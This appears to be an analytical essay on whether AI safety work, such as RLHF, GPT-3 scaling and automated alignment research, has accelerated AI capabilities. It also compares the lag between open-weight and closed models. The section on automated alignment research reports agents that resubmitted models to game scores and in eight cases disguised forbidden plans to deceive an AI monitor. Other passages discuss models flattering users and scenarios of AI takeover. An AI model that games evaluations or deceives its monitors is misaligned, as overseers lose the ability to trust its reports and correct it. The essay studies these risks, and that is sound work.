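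Anthropic's decision to keep its assistant private suggests that research and release had very different effects. Christiano says the company deliberately didn't release it, although it believed that public demonstrations would help it raise money. The assistant attracted almost no attention outside the company. He concludes that critics should object when a company generates publicity to gain an advantage, and worry less about the safety research that makes a product possible. But researchers rarely control the release. Christiano, for example, had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

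### Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3

Christiano is more concerned that safety-minded people sped up AI by training large language models than through RLHF. He thinks the field consistently put too much effort into clever ideas and too little money into making models bigger. In his view, almost all the acceleration that safety-minded people caused came from correcting this mistake sooner, especially by training GPT-3.

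Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT, which had no particular connection with safety. It used the transformer, which Google researchers had invented. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei then pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because he thought larger models would help alignment research. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, that his team had struggled to make language models obey instructions and had decided to "just make the language models stronger".

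Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. Mallaby names Christiano as another supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

Other developers soon trained similar models, helped by the publicity around GPT-3. Hao argues that only OpenAI, with its unusual funding and leadership, could have started the race to build huge language models. Ngo disagrees, saying that she underestimates the effect of cheaper chips. If the cost of computation halves every two years, for example, a $10 million training run costs $2.5 million four years later, and many more organisations can afford it. One of Ngo's commenters estimated that the whole AI safety community had sped up AI by two to four years at most. The commenter offered no calculation, but even six months would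 be far more than anyone in the ChatGPT debate attributed to RLHF.

Amodei and his colleagues set out to build more capable models and believed that doing so would help safety, so this acceleration did not come from a safety experiment that turned out to have an unexpected use. The case shows how much a few people can change when they control a large training run, but it is weak evidence about the side effects of an ordinary safety paper.

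### DeepMind's turn to language models

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, remembers that the company had little interest in language models. Its leaders preferred to train AI systems in virtual worlds, partly because they thought intelligence needed some kind of body and surroundings to learn from. As far as he recalls, the only people working on language there in 2018 and 2019 were teaching characters in game-like environments to follow spoken or written instructions. The company paid relatively little attention even to GPT-2.

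Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had trained unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could urge them to work faster. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, which argued that human writing already contains what people have learned from such experience. In 2020, he and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

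Sparrow followed. Hassabis later said he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but that the raw models had not been much fun to talk to and "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is better evidence for Habryka's side than Sydney is, because Hassabis ran a company that tried RLHF and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But he was comparing RLHF with the raw models, so we can't tell from his remark whether imitation would have been enough.

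Irving probably brought DeepMind into the race sooner, but perhaps not by much. GPT-3 became public in May 2020, and anyone at DeepMind could then see what larger language models could do. Researchers elsewhere in Google were building their own language models, including LaMDA and PaLM. If Irving had stayed at OpenAI, DeepMind would plausibly have changed course some months later. His influence came from knowing about a competitor's secret work, and that advantage lasted only until OpenAI published.

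Ngo recalls people arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning agents, so speeding up language models would be good for safety. He doubts that they were sincere, since safety researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to language models. Irving, who has since moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thinks the arguments for doing it are often correct, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day.

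### Keeping chain-of-thought prompting quiet

Conjecture thinks that silence about chain-of-thought prompting slowed AI progress, but Christiano doubts it. Ngo gives the example of Janus, a writer who experiments with language models. As Ngo understands it, she knew about the technique more than a year before it became widely known, but did little to publicise it because she feared speeding up capabilities.

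A commenter on *What just happened?* had also pushed hard for EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source language models, not to publicise the technique widely. The commenter is now unsure whether this made any difference and whether they would do it again. That view is closer to Christiano's than to Conjecture's.

A year of silence from one group would have delayed the technique by a year only if nobody else had noticed it and existing models could already have benefited from it. If developers were already discussing the idea among themselves, as Christiano says, the delay was probably shorter, and its effect on advanced AI smaller still. The decision could still have been reasonable, since the group may have lost little by staying silent. But others who held back say it hurt them. A member of a Prague research group recalls discussing several promising ways to improve language models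 in early 2023, including giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts. The group published none of them and returned to theoretical work. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff, and received almost no credit for its restraint.

The historical record underrepresents cases where someone delayed AI progress by keeping an idea private. Usually only a few friends know about the idea, so other people can't see the delay, whereas they can trace a company's use of a published idea.

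### What the safety work achieved

Marks objected that Ngo had left out the benefits, but he accepts many of Ngo's examples of alignment research making AI more profitable. He thinks this is almost inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he also thinks things could be much worse now. One benefit is that today's models are restrained, although he acknowledges that they sometimes cause moderate harm under certain conditions.

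Another benefit Marks mentions is that current models write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. A different kind of AI might have reasoned in a form nobody could read. It might also have been excellent at tasks with a measurable result, such as making money, but almost useless for tasks that depend on judgement, such as helping people investigate a misbehaving AI system or summarise what was going wrong. Marks thinks building AI from language models probably contributed to all these advantages.

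If he is right, the decision to scale up language models produced both the largest acceleration and some of the largest benefits. Both have to be judged against the same estimate of what would have happened otherwise. If another company would have built large language models two years later, safety-minded people brought the dangers forward by two years, but they cannot claim credit for readable reasoning, which the world would have ended up with anyway. If AI's reasoning would otherwise have been less readable, they can claim more credit for the benefits, but they also had more influence on AI's development. One commenter on Ngo's post accused defenders of capabilities work of "a kind of accounting fraud" for assuming that the good effects of their work depended on them while the bad effects would have happened anyway.

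RLHF raises the same problem. Christiano says its main benefit was to let researchers start sooner on harder problems, such as supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ngo replies that, roughly speaking, this next stage never came. Anthropic increasingly used AI systems to judge AI behaviour, and he sees little sign of a principled method for people to check the results. Christiano has conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well with GPT-3, and that some of it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considers this the most convincing argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have worked on something else until better models arrived.

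Marks still thinks RLHF was the right first step. He and Ngo agree that many things have gone better than expected. Ngo attributes most of this to luck and warns against treating the results as evidence that the strategy was good. Marks accepts that luck played a large part, but thinks safety work helped too. Neither has offered a way to measure how much of the good behaviour of today's models comes from research that would not otherwise have happened by now.

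### Who had large effects, and when

The largest effects seem to have come from a few people who controlled a training run or a product release, or who knew what a competitor was doing. Anyone could read the 2017 RLHF paper, but for the next five years the main companies that turned the method into chatbots employed its developers or their former colleagues. Expertise and conviction seem to have spread through job changes at least as much as through publication. A safety researcher who moves to a new company may therefore affect capabilities more than one who publishes another paper.

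Most of these decisions fell in the second phase, between 2020 and November 2022. Few companies could train a large language model then, and many people in the industry still doubted it was worth the money, so one person could change what a company did. RLHF began in the first phase, but it had little commercial effect until language models improved. The release of ChatGPT then brought in so much money and competition that a similar demonstration today would probably change much less. There has been no comparable case since then. That could mean individual researchers now matter less, or only that companies have become more secretive about where their advances come from.

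Successful projects are also easier to remember than failures. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had warned about the dangers of AGI, started a secretive team there to build it. The team spent some time on a huge virtual world in which AI systems would hunt and eat each other, as animals do in evolution. As far as Ngo knows, nothing came of it, even though the team had the resources of a leading company. A list of only RLHF, GPT-3 and Gopher would exaggerate how often work by safety-minded researchers speeds up AI.

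## How much of AI capability is really public

People who say that AI is now widely available usually mean that anyone can use it. "Public" could also mean that anyone can download a system, read how its developer made it, or afford to make the next one. A university that understands a training method in detail may still lack the chips to apply it. The replaceability argument, that somebody else would soon have made the same advance, depends on how many people have the methods and the money, and the number of chatbot users is weak evidence of that.

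### Systems that anyone can use or download

The use of AI has spread furthest: ChatGPT probably reaches close to a billion people a week, according to Anson Ho of Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But outsiders can use only what a company decides to release. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and its database lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Companies also restrict the models they release. A developer that keeps control of a model can watch for misuse, block some requests, ban users and withdraw the model.

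Users can remove any such restrictions from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on the ECI, Epoch's combined index. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the time since that date as the lag. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and treated a leader as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of them.

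That rule favors open models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). The real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch cannot score closed models that outsiders have barely tested.

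The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

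On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the attack results weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged behind closed ones by six to ten months. So the gap narrowed on these tasks, while Epoch's estimate of the general gap rose slightly from the three months it reported in October 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

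AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It also says the results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later test, AISI and its American counterpart found the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

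All these lags measure how long ago a model first reached the level open models have now, which may differ from how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, the best closed model had reached 60. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, the measured lag will look short until open models try to match it.

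### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

The best-known example of fast reproduction is reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine learning tasks. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on that benchmark.

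DeepSeek also used less computation than OpenAI. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho attributes this partly to the general improvement in methods. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold every year, it falls by about half in four months. Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the computation to train. Ho does not claim to know how much distillation DeepSeek used.

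The case shows that a company can keep a training method private and still lose most of its lead within months. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek would have built R1 by January 2025 without o1. Competitors learned from OpenAI's release that long reasoning was worth pursuing, and they could measure their own models against o1. DeepSeek may also have started work before September 2024. If a company uses a method only internally, competitors see no demonstration and have no outputs to learn from, so they may take much longer to find it.

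### What developers keep to themselves

Downloading a model does not reveal how to make it. The downloaded parameters do not come with the training data, the failed experiments or the reasons for each choice, and developers vary in how much of this they publish. Outsiders often do not even know how much computation a company spends on the later stages of training, which is one reason Ho found no reliable estimate of progress in those stages.

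Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the effect of private methods in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training computation, its release period and its developer. If a company's models consistently score higher than their computation and release period would predict, the company probably has an advantage that others lack. These advantages explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models. Microsoft used computation about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times.

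Not all of a company's advantage is secret knowledge. Mertens and colleagues include good data and help from a larger "teacher" model in that advantage, but they count only the model's own computation. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from synthetic data (text that other models had written), which could account for much of Microsoft's figure. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between a company's better and worse models, so even a company with good methods doesn't always benefit from them.

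Private methods may not spread quickly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, lists several reasons. A company may keep an algorithm secret or own data that nobody else has, and some improvements work only with its combination of models, hardware and supporting software. Any of these would slow these developers, though in the paper's model they still catch up eventually if at least some progress is shared.

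There is little direct evidence on how long training methods stay secret. R1 suggests only months when everyone can see the results. Mertens and colleagues found lasting company advantages, which might suggest longer, but they assigned each company a single average for the whole period. A company that kept one secret for two years would look the same as one that lost its secret every six months and found a new one each time.

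### Who can afford the next model

Far fewer organisations can afford to train a new frontier model than can download an old one. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training computation. In their data, the computation used to train the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

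The 5,000-fold estimate may be too high, since companies rarely disclose how much computation their models used. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which came out after the study's data ended, used only about 600 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, the study's best model from the first year. But even that increase is far larger than the gain from shared methods. Epoch also estimates that GPT-5 used about seven times as much computation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model from April 2026, and that Grok 4 used about fifty times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

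One researcher's idea could matter more, relative to a company's budget, than these results suggest. Ho points out that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which he thinks better data probably explains. The study's data also ends in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. Only a few companies have enough money to train a frontier model, but among them, a better method could still determine how capable a model they get for that money.

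### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less computation. Researchers agree that it is fast but disagree widely about how fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 known scores using

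$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on benchmark $b$ rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Putting every model on one scale made it possible to estimate how the computation needed for a given level of capability falls over time.

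*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, takes a simpler approach. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation so far, and the slope gives the rate of progress. An older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to earlier systems. The table gives the papers' estimates of how many times less computation developers need each year to reach the same capability, mostly as listed in Ho's review.

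| Estimate | Times less computation each year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median of the slopes | 16 | – |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's personal guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

If a model costs $1 billion to train today and only the methods improve, Ho's central guess means matching it will cost $10 million in two years. At the slow end of his range it will cost $250 million, and at the fast end $400,000. Some of the spread comes from having few models to compare. One of MIRI's lines implies a 30,000-fold improvement in a year, which Ho treats as an obvious outlier.

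The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's measures catching up, meaning how quickly an existing capability becomes cheap, which distillation from stronger models helps with. It doesn't measure how fast the frontier would advance if computation stood still. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a similar problem with three well-known estimates that nearly agree. Two are about training and one is about the cost of running models, so their agreement is largely a coincidence. A high rate of catching up is good evidence that today's abilities will soon be cheap, but much weaker evidence of how far a new idea would move the frontier.

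### A few large ideas or many small ones

One person's contribution matters more if progress comes from a few large ideas rather than thousands of small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the older estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance.

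Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Small improvements therefore seemed unable to explain most of the 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers found the missing gains when they compared models of different sizes. Suppose a task needs computation $T$ with an old method and $T/f(T)$ with a new one. If $f$ is constant, the new method saves every developer the same proportion of computation, but if $f$ grows with $T$, the largest developers save the largest proportion. The gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

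Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the scale of 2023 models. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers then gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400.$$

If every doubling counts equally, two changes account for 88 percent of this total. On these figures, progress comes from a few large ideas and many small refinements.

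The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. The new total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues say the rest could come from better data or from many small innovations they did not test. Ho thinks better data probably accounts for much of the progress since GPT-2. Companies spend billions on data, and much of that work may be small improvements that nobody publishes.

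Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains depended on scale, and use an extreme case to show what could follow. Let $C$ be capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training computation, with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

When $A$ is 10 and $T$ is 100, doubling $A$ doubles capability, but when both are 100, doubling $A$ doesn't increase capability until the developer also has more computation. In the second case, a brilliant idea could go unused for years. However, researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies were scaling up, and they might look for other kinds of improvement if computation stopped growing.

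If progress is this uneven, a few safety projects could well cause most of the side effects, as the objection to Christiano's average supposed. But even a modest refinement can matter. At the twelvefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, a method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient adds about two months of progress, provided it still works at frontier scale and the leading companies have nothing equivalent. Often one of those conditions won't hold.

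The large ideas are also hard to recognise early. A method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive on the small models that most academic and safety researchers can afford. Ho thinks RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models like GPT-2, although they became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Conversely, many ideas that look good on small models fail on large ones. So a researcher who sees little improvement from a method on a small model cannot conclude that publishing it is harmless. If the method does work better at scale, the companies with the most computation will benefit most.

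### What a short lag does to the harm

The spread of existing AI makes some work safer to publish. A paper explaining how to reach GPT-4's level would help almost nobody now. DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, scores about 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI's estimates suggest it took a fifth of the computation to train. Reproducing an existing capability can still do harm if the only existing version has safeguards and the new one doesn't. But once several versions without safeguards are available, one more makes little difference.

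This reasoning does not apply to an ability that no system has yet. Wide use of today's models does not cancel the effect of a method that makes the next model possible. That effect depends on how soon somebody else would have found the method, and the lag between closed and open models is a poor guide to that.

Suppose a leading company reaches a new level of hacking ability in January, thanks to an idea from a safety paper, and an open-weight model matches it in May. The measured lag is four months, whether or not the paper helped the open developer get there sooner. If the open developer was already on course for May, the paper changed little outside the leading company. But if the open developer trained on outputs from the leading company's model and would otherwise have needed until the following January, the paper made the ability downloadable eight months sooner.

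The same problem affects comparisons between leading companies. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which puts the companies roughly four months apart. A gap that small shows that each company could soon replace the others' products, but not that it would have come up with their ideas on its own.

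If followers mostly copy, a short lag, such as four months, makes a frontier advance more harmful because defenders have less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Once an open model with those abilities is released, nobody can recall it, and running it may be cheap. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

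A short lag also leaves a cautious leader less time to spend on safety before a competitor catches up. Its main benefit is that no single company keeps a powerful ability to itself for long, so people who worry most about one developer gaining too much power may welcome it. People who worry about misuse or racing have reason to fear it. For them, a four-month lag makes a careless contribution to the frontier less serious only if the followers would have reached the same capability without that contribution.

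## Which kinds of safety work could speed up AI today

Safety work can speed up frontier AI development only if it gives leading developers something they lack, such as a better training method, a useful test or a skilled employee. Some kinds of safety work have documented cases of this, while others have little more than a plausible mechanism. Automated alignment research could have the largest effect because it may strengthen the feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI.

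### AI agents that fix alignment faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten alignment faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

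For each fault, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the code and score for the others to build on. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the outputs of a stronger model.

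Every fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}.$$

Raising a score from 60 to 90 percent, for example, closes three-quarters of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. Chen and colleagues set this mean to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

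For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues tested further also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20 percent.

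The contest was uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing it tested. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company can afford many attempts.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the best retrained model scored 65 percent on simulated conversations that tested for all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, while two published training pipelines for other models used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test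 covered only these ten faults.

### Whether the skill carries over to capabilities

A developer could replace the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks and use the same agents to look for ways to make models smarter. Chen and colleagues published their code, so anyone can try this. They also reported clues about what makes such agents effective. When they removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, although they ran each version only once.

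The leading companies probably learn little from this, since they can easily build similar agents themselves. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already released the code for an agent that fixes safety faults. Smaller developers may gain more.

Fixing faults with little effort could also speed up AI, even if nobody reuses the agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment problems may hold back capabilities directly, because developers cannot make good use of systems they can't control, either as products or for automated research.

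So far, the agents have succeeded only on faults that somebody has already turned into a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. In March 2026, Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI was rapidly automating the technical work of alignment research but not the judgement it needs. He expected that people would still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones mattered for at least another 18 months.

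Chen and colleagues themselves warn that this limit may favour capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a reason to expect AI labour to speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Capabilities research needs a lot of computing power, while making AI trustworthy probably depends more on thinking, which AI can supply in large quantities. Suppose research output is proportional to $L^a K^{1-a}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is computing power, and that $a$ is 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for capabilities. If AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power stays the same, safety research speeds up 6.3 times and capabilities research 2.5 times. These exponents are invented, but safety research would speed up more whenever $a$ is higher for safety than for capabilities.

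The extra labour is useful only if people can tell good safety research from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, warns that automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. This could happen even if the AI was not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to deceive the monitor by disguising a forbidden plan.

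### Ngo's objection and Marks's plan

In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He says that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models, especially if they had wanted to improve conceptual reasoning. Nobody can check what would have happened, but both kinds of research involve forming hypotheses, writing code and interpreting experiments.

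The objection applies more to training a model to do research than to using an existing one. Chen and colleagues used a general model on safety problems, which adds to capabilities only if the fixes or the software around the model improve them. A company that trains its next model to be better at alignment research will probably also make it better at capabilities research, and the company can decide later how to use it.

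Marks defends a plan that depends on such researchers. Each generation of AI must not take over, and it must help people make sure the next generation doesn't either and is just as helpful. Each generation must therefore be good at safety work and not sabotage it. Marks argues that if the plan has any chance of working, people should care a great deal about making each generation slightly more useful for safety and slightly less inclined to sabotage.

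Ngo replies that nobody has a reliable measure of how close an AI system is to taking over, so a company could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. He compares the company to a British governor of India who was vastly outnumbered and stayed in control only because the population was divided. Copies of one model may unite much more easily. He would rather ask whether AI is gaining more power for itself than people gain by using it.

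The plan also requires each generation of AI to make the next one safe. If each of ten generations has an independent 98 percent chance of doing so, all ten succeed about 82 percent of the time. Faster progress leaves less time to check each generation, so people who believe in the plan have a strong reason to avoid unnecessary acceleration. Marks's argument can justify some side effects if automated safety research works well enough, but it doesn't show that the side effects are small.

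### Speeding up useful capabilities on purpose

Some people want to speed up the capabilities that safety research needs. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wants AI to be able to automate safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones. This requires skills that companies may neglect, such as reasoning about confusing questions and making good decisions when feedback is poor. If those skills arrived early, developers could hand safety research to a weaker AI, which would be less likely to plot against them and easier to control. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes a similar case for joint projects between countries and argues that earlier proposals overlooked the value of speeding up helpful capabilities.

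Suppose AI will be able to automate safety research in 24 months and will become dangerous in 30, leaving a six-month window. A project that brings automated safety research forward by four months and dangerous AI forward by one widens the window to nine months. If it brings both forward by four months, the window stays the same and everyone else has four months less to prepare.

Critics doubt that anyone can advance alignment research without also advancing capabilities research. Current AI systems reason badly when there is no known answer to check against, which holds back both kinds of research. Improvements in one skill also spread to others. Training on logic puzzles has made models better at unrelated maths problems, and chain-of-thought prompting seemed harmless before it helped inspire reasoning models.

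If AI arrives sooner overall, people whose work takes a fixed amount of time lose a lot, such as those campaigning for a pause or building a system to verify how countries use their chips. AI that is better at philosophy does not speed up this work much. If AI could help with political campaigns, the companies with the best models could also use it to oppose a pause.

Critics also question whether skill is what AI systems lack for safety research. Before handing this research over, developers need to trust a system as well as find it competent, and current models still flatter users and sometimes ignore the rules they were trained to follow. Ordinary progress in AI may make systems more competent without making them more trustworthy. Redwood Research partly agrees, and expects companies to deal with at least some of the hardest problems in preparing AI for this role for normal commercial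 reasons.

Defenders of deliberate acceleration sometimes answer that a small safety group can't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because companies have already found the easy improvements. But they also assume that companies neglect these skills and that a small group could improve them. Both arguments can hold only if the skills have little to do with capabilities research, which critics dispute.

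Redwood Research says that making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress, and it sees little reason to do this under most circumstances, though it accepts that some general acceleration "might be unavoidable". There is a stronger case for improving a narrow skill, such as proving theorems in a branch of maths that a particular safety method needs. Researchers could test whether a skill is narrow by training a small model on it and checking whether the model also gets better at machine learning research, although a larger model might behave differently.

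### Grading work that has no answer key

Companies can train models on maths and code because a program can check many of the answers, but a research plan or a legal argument has no answer key. Scalable oversight researchers look for reliable ways to judge such work, and companies can also use those methods to reward models during training. They could then extend what worked for maths and code to many other jobs.

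Ngo thinks this may be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most of the resulting methods to be good enough to produce valuable training data for current models but not good enough to oversee much more capable ones. If so, the work would speed up AI today without doing much to make later models safe.

An early experiment at OpenAI showed that better judgement of a model's work can improve its answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a reward model to assess each step of a maths solution instead of only the final answer. When they used it to choose the best of many attempted solutions, the chosen solutions were right for 78 percent of a sample of competition problems, a higher share than with a reward model that assessed only final answers. The researchers recommended the method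 partly for safety, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of.

Developers now have commercial reasons to work on harder cases. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge grade answers to medical questions against detailed checklists and used the grades as a training reward. This improved results on a health benchmark by at least a quarter in the best case, compared with asking the judge for a single overall rating. Such work makes any one safety group's contribution easier to replace, but it also shows that a new way of judging answers can quickly become a training method.

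Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) proposes using AI to help with scalable oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a simplified version of the problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. A good solution could help people supervise AI smarter than themselves, but it could also help companies draw out abilities in their models that the trainers lack.

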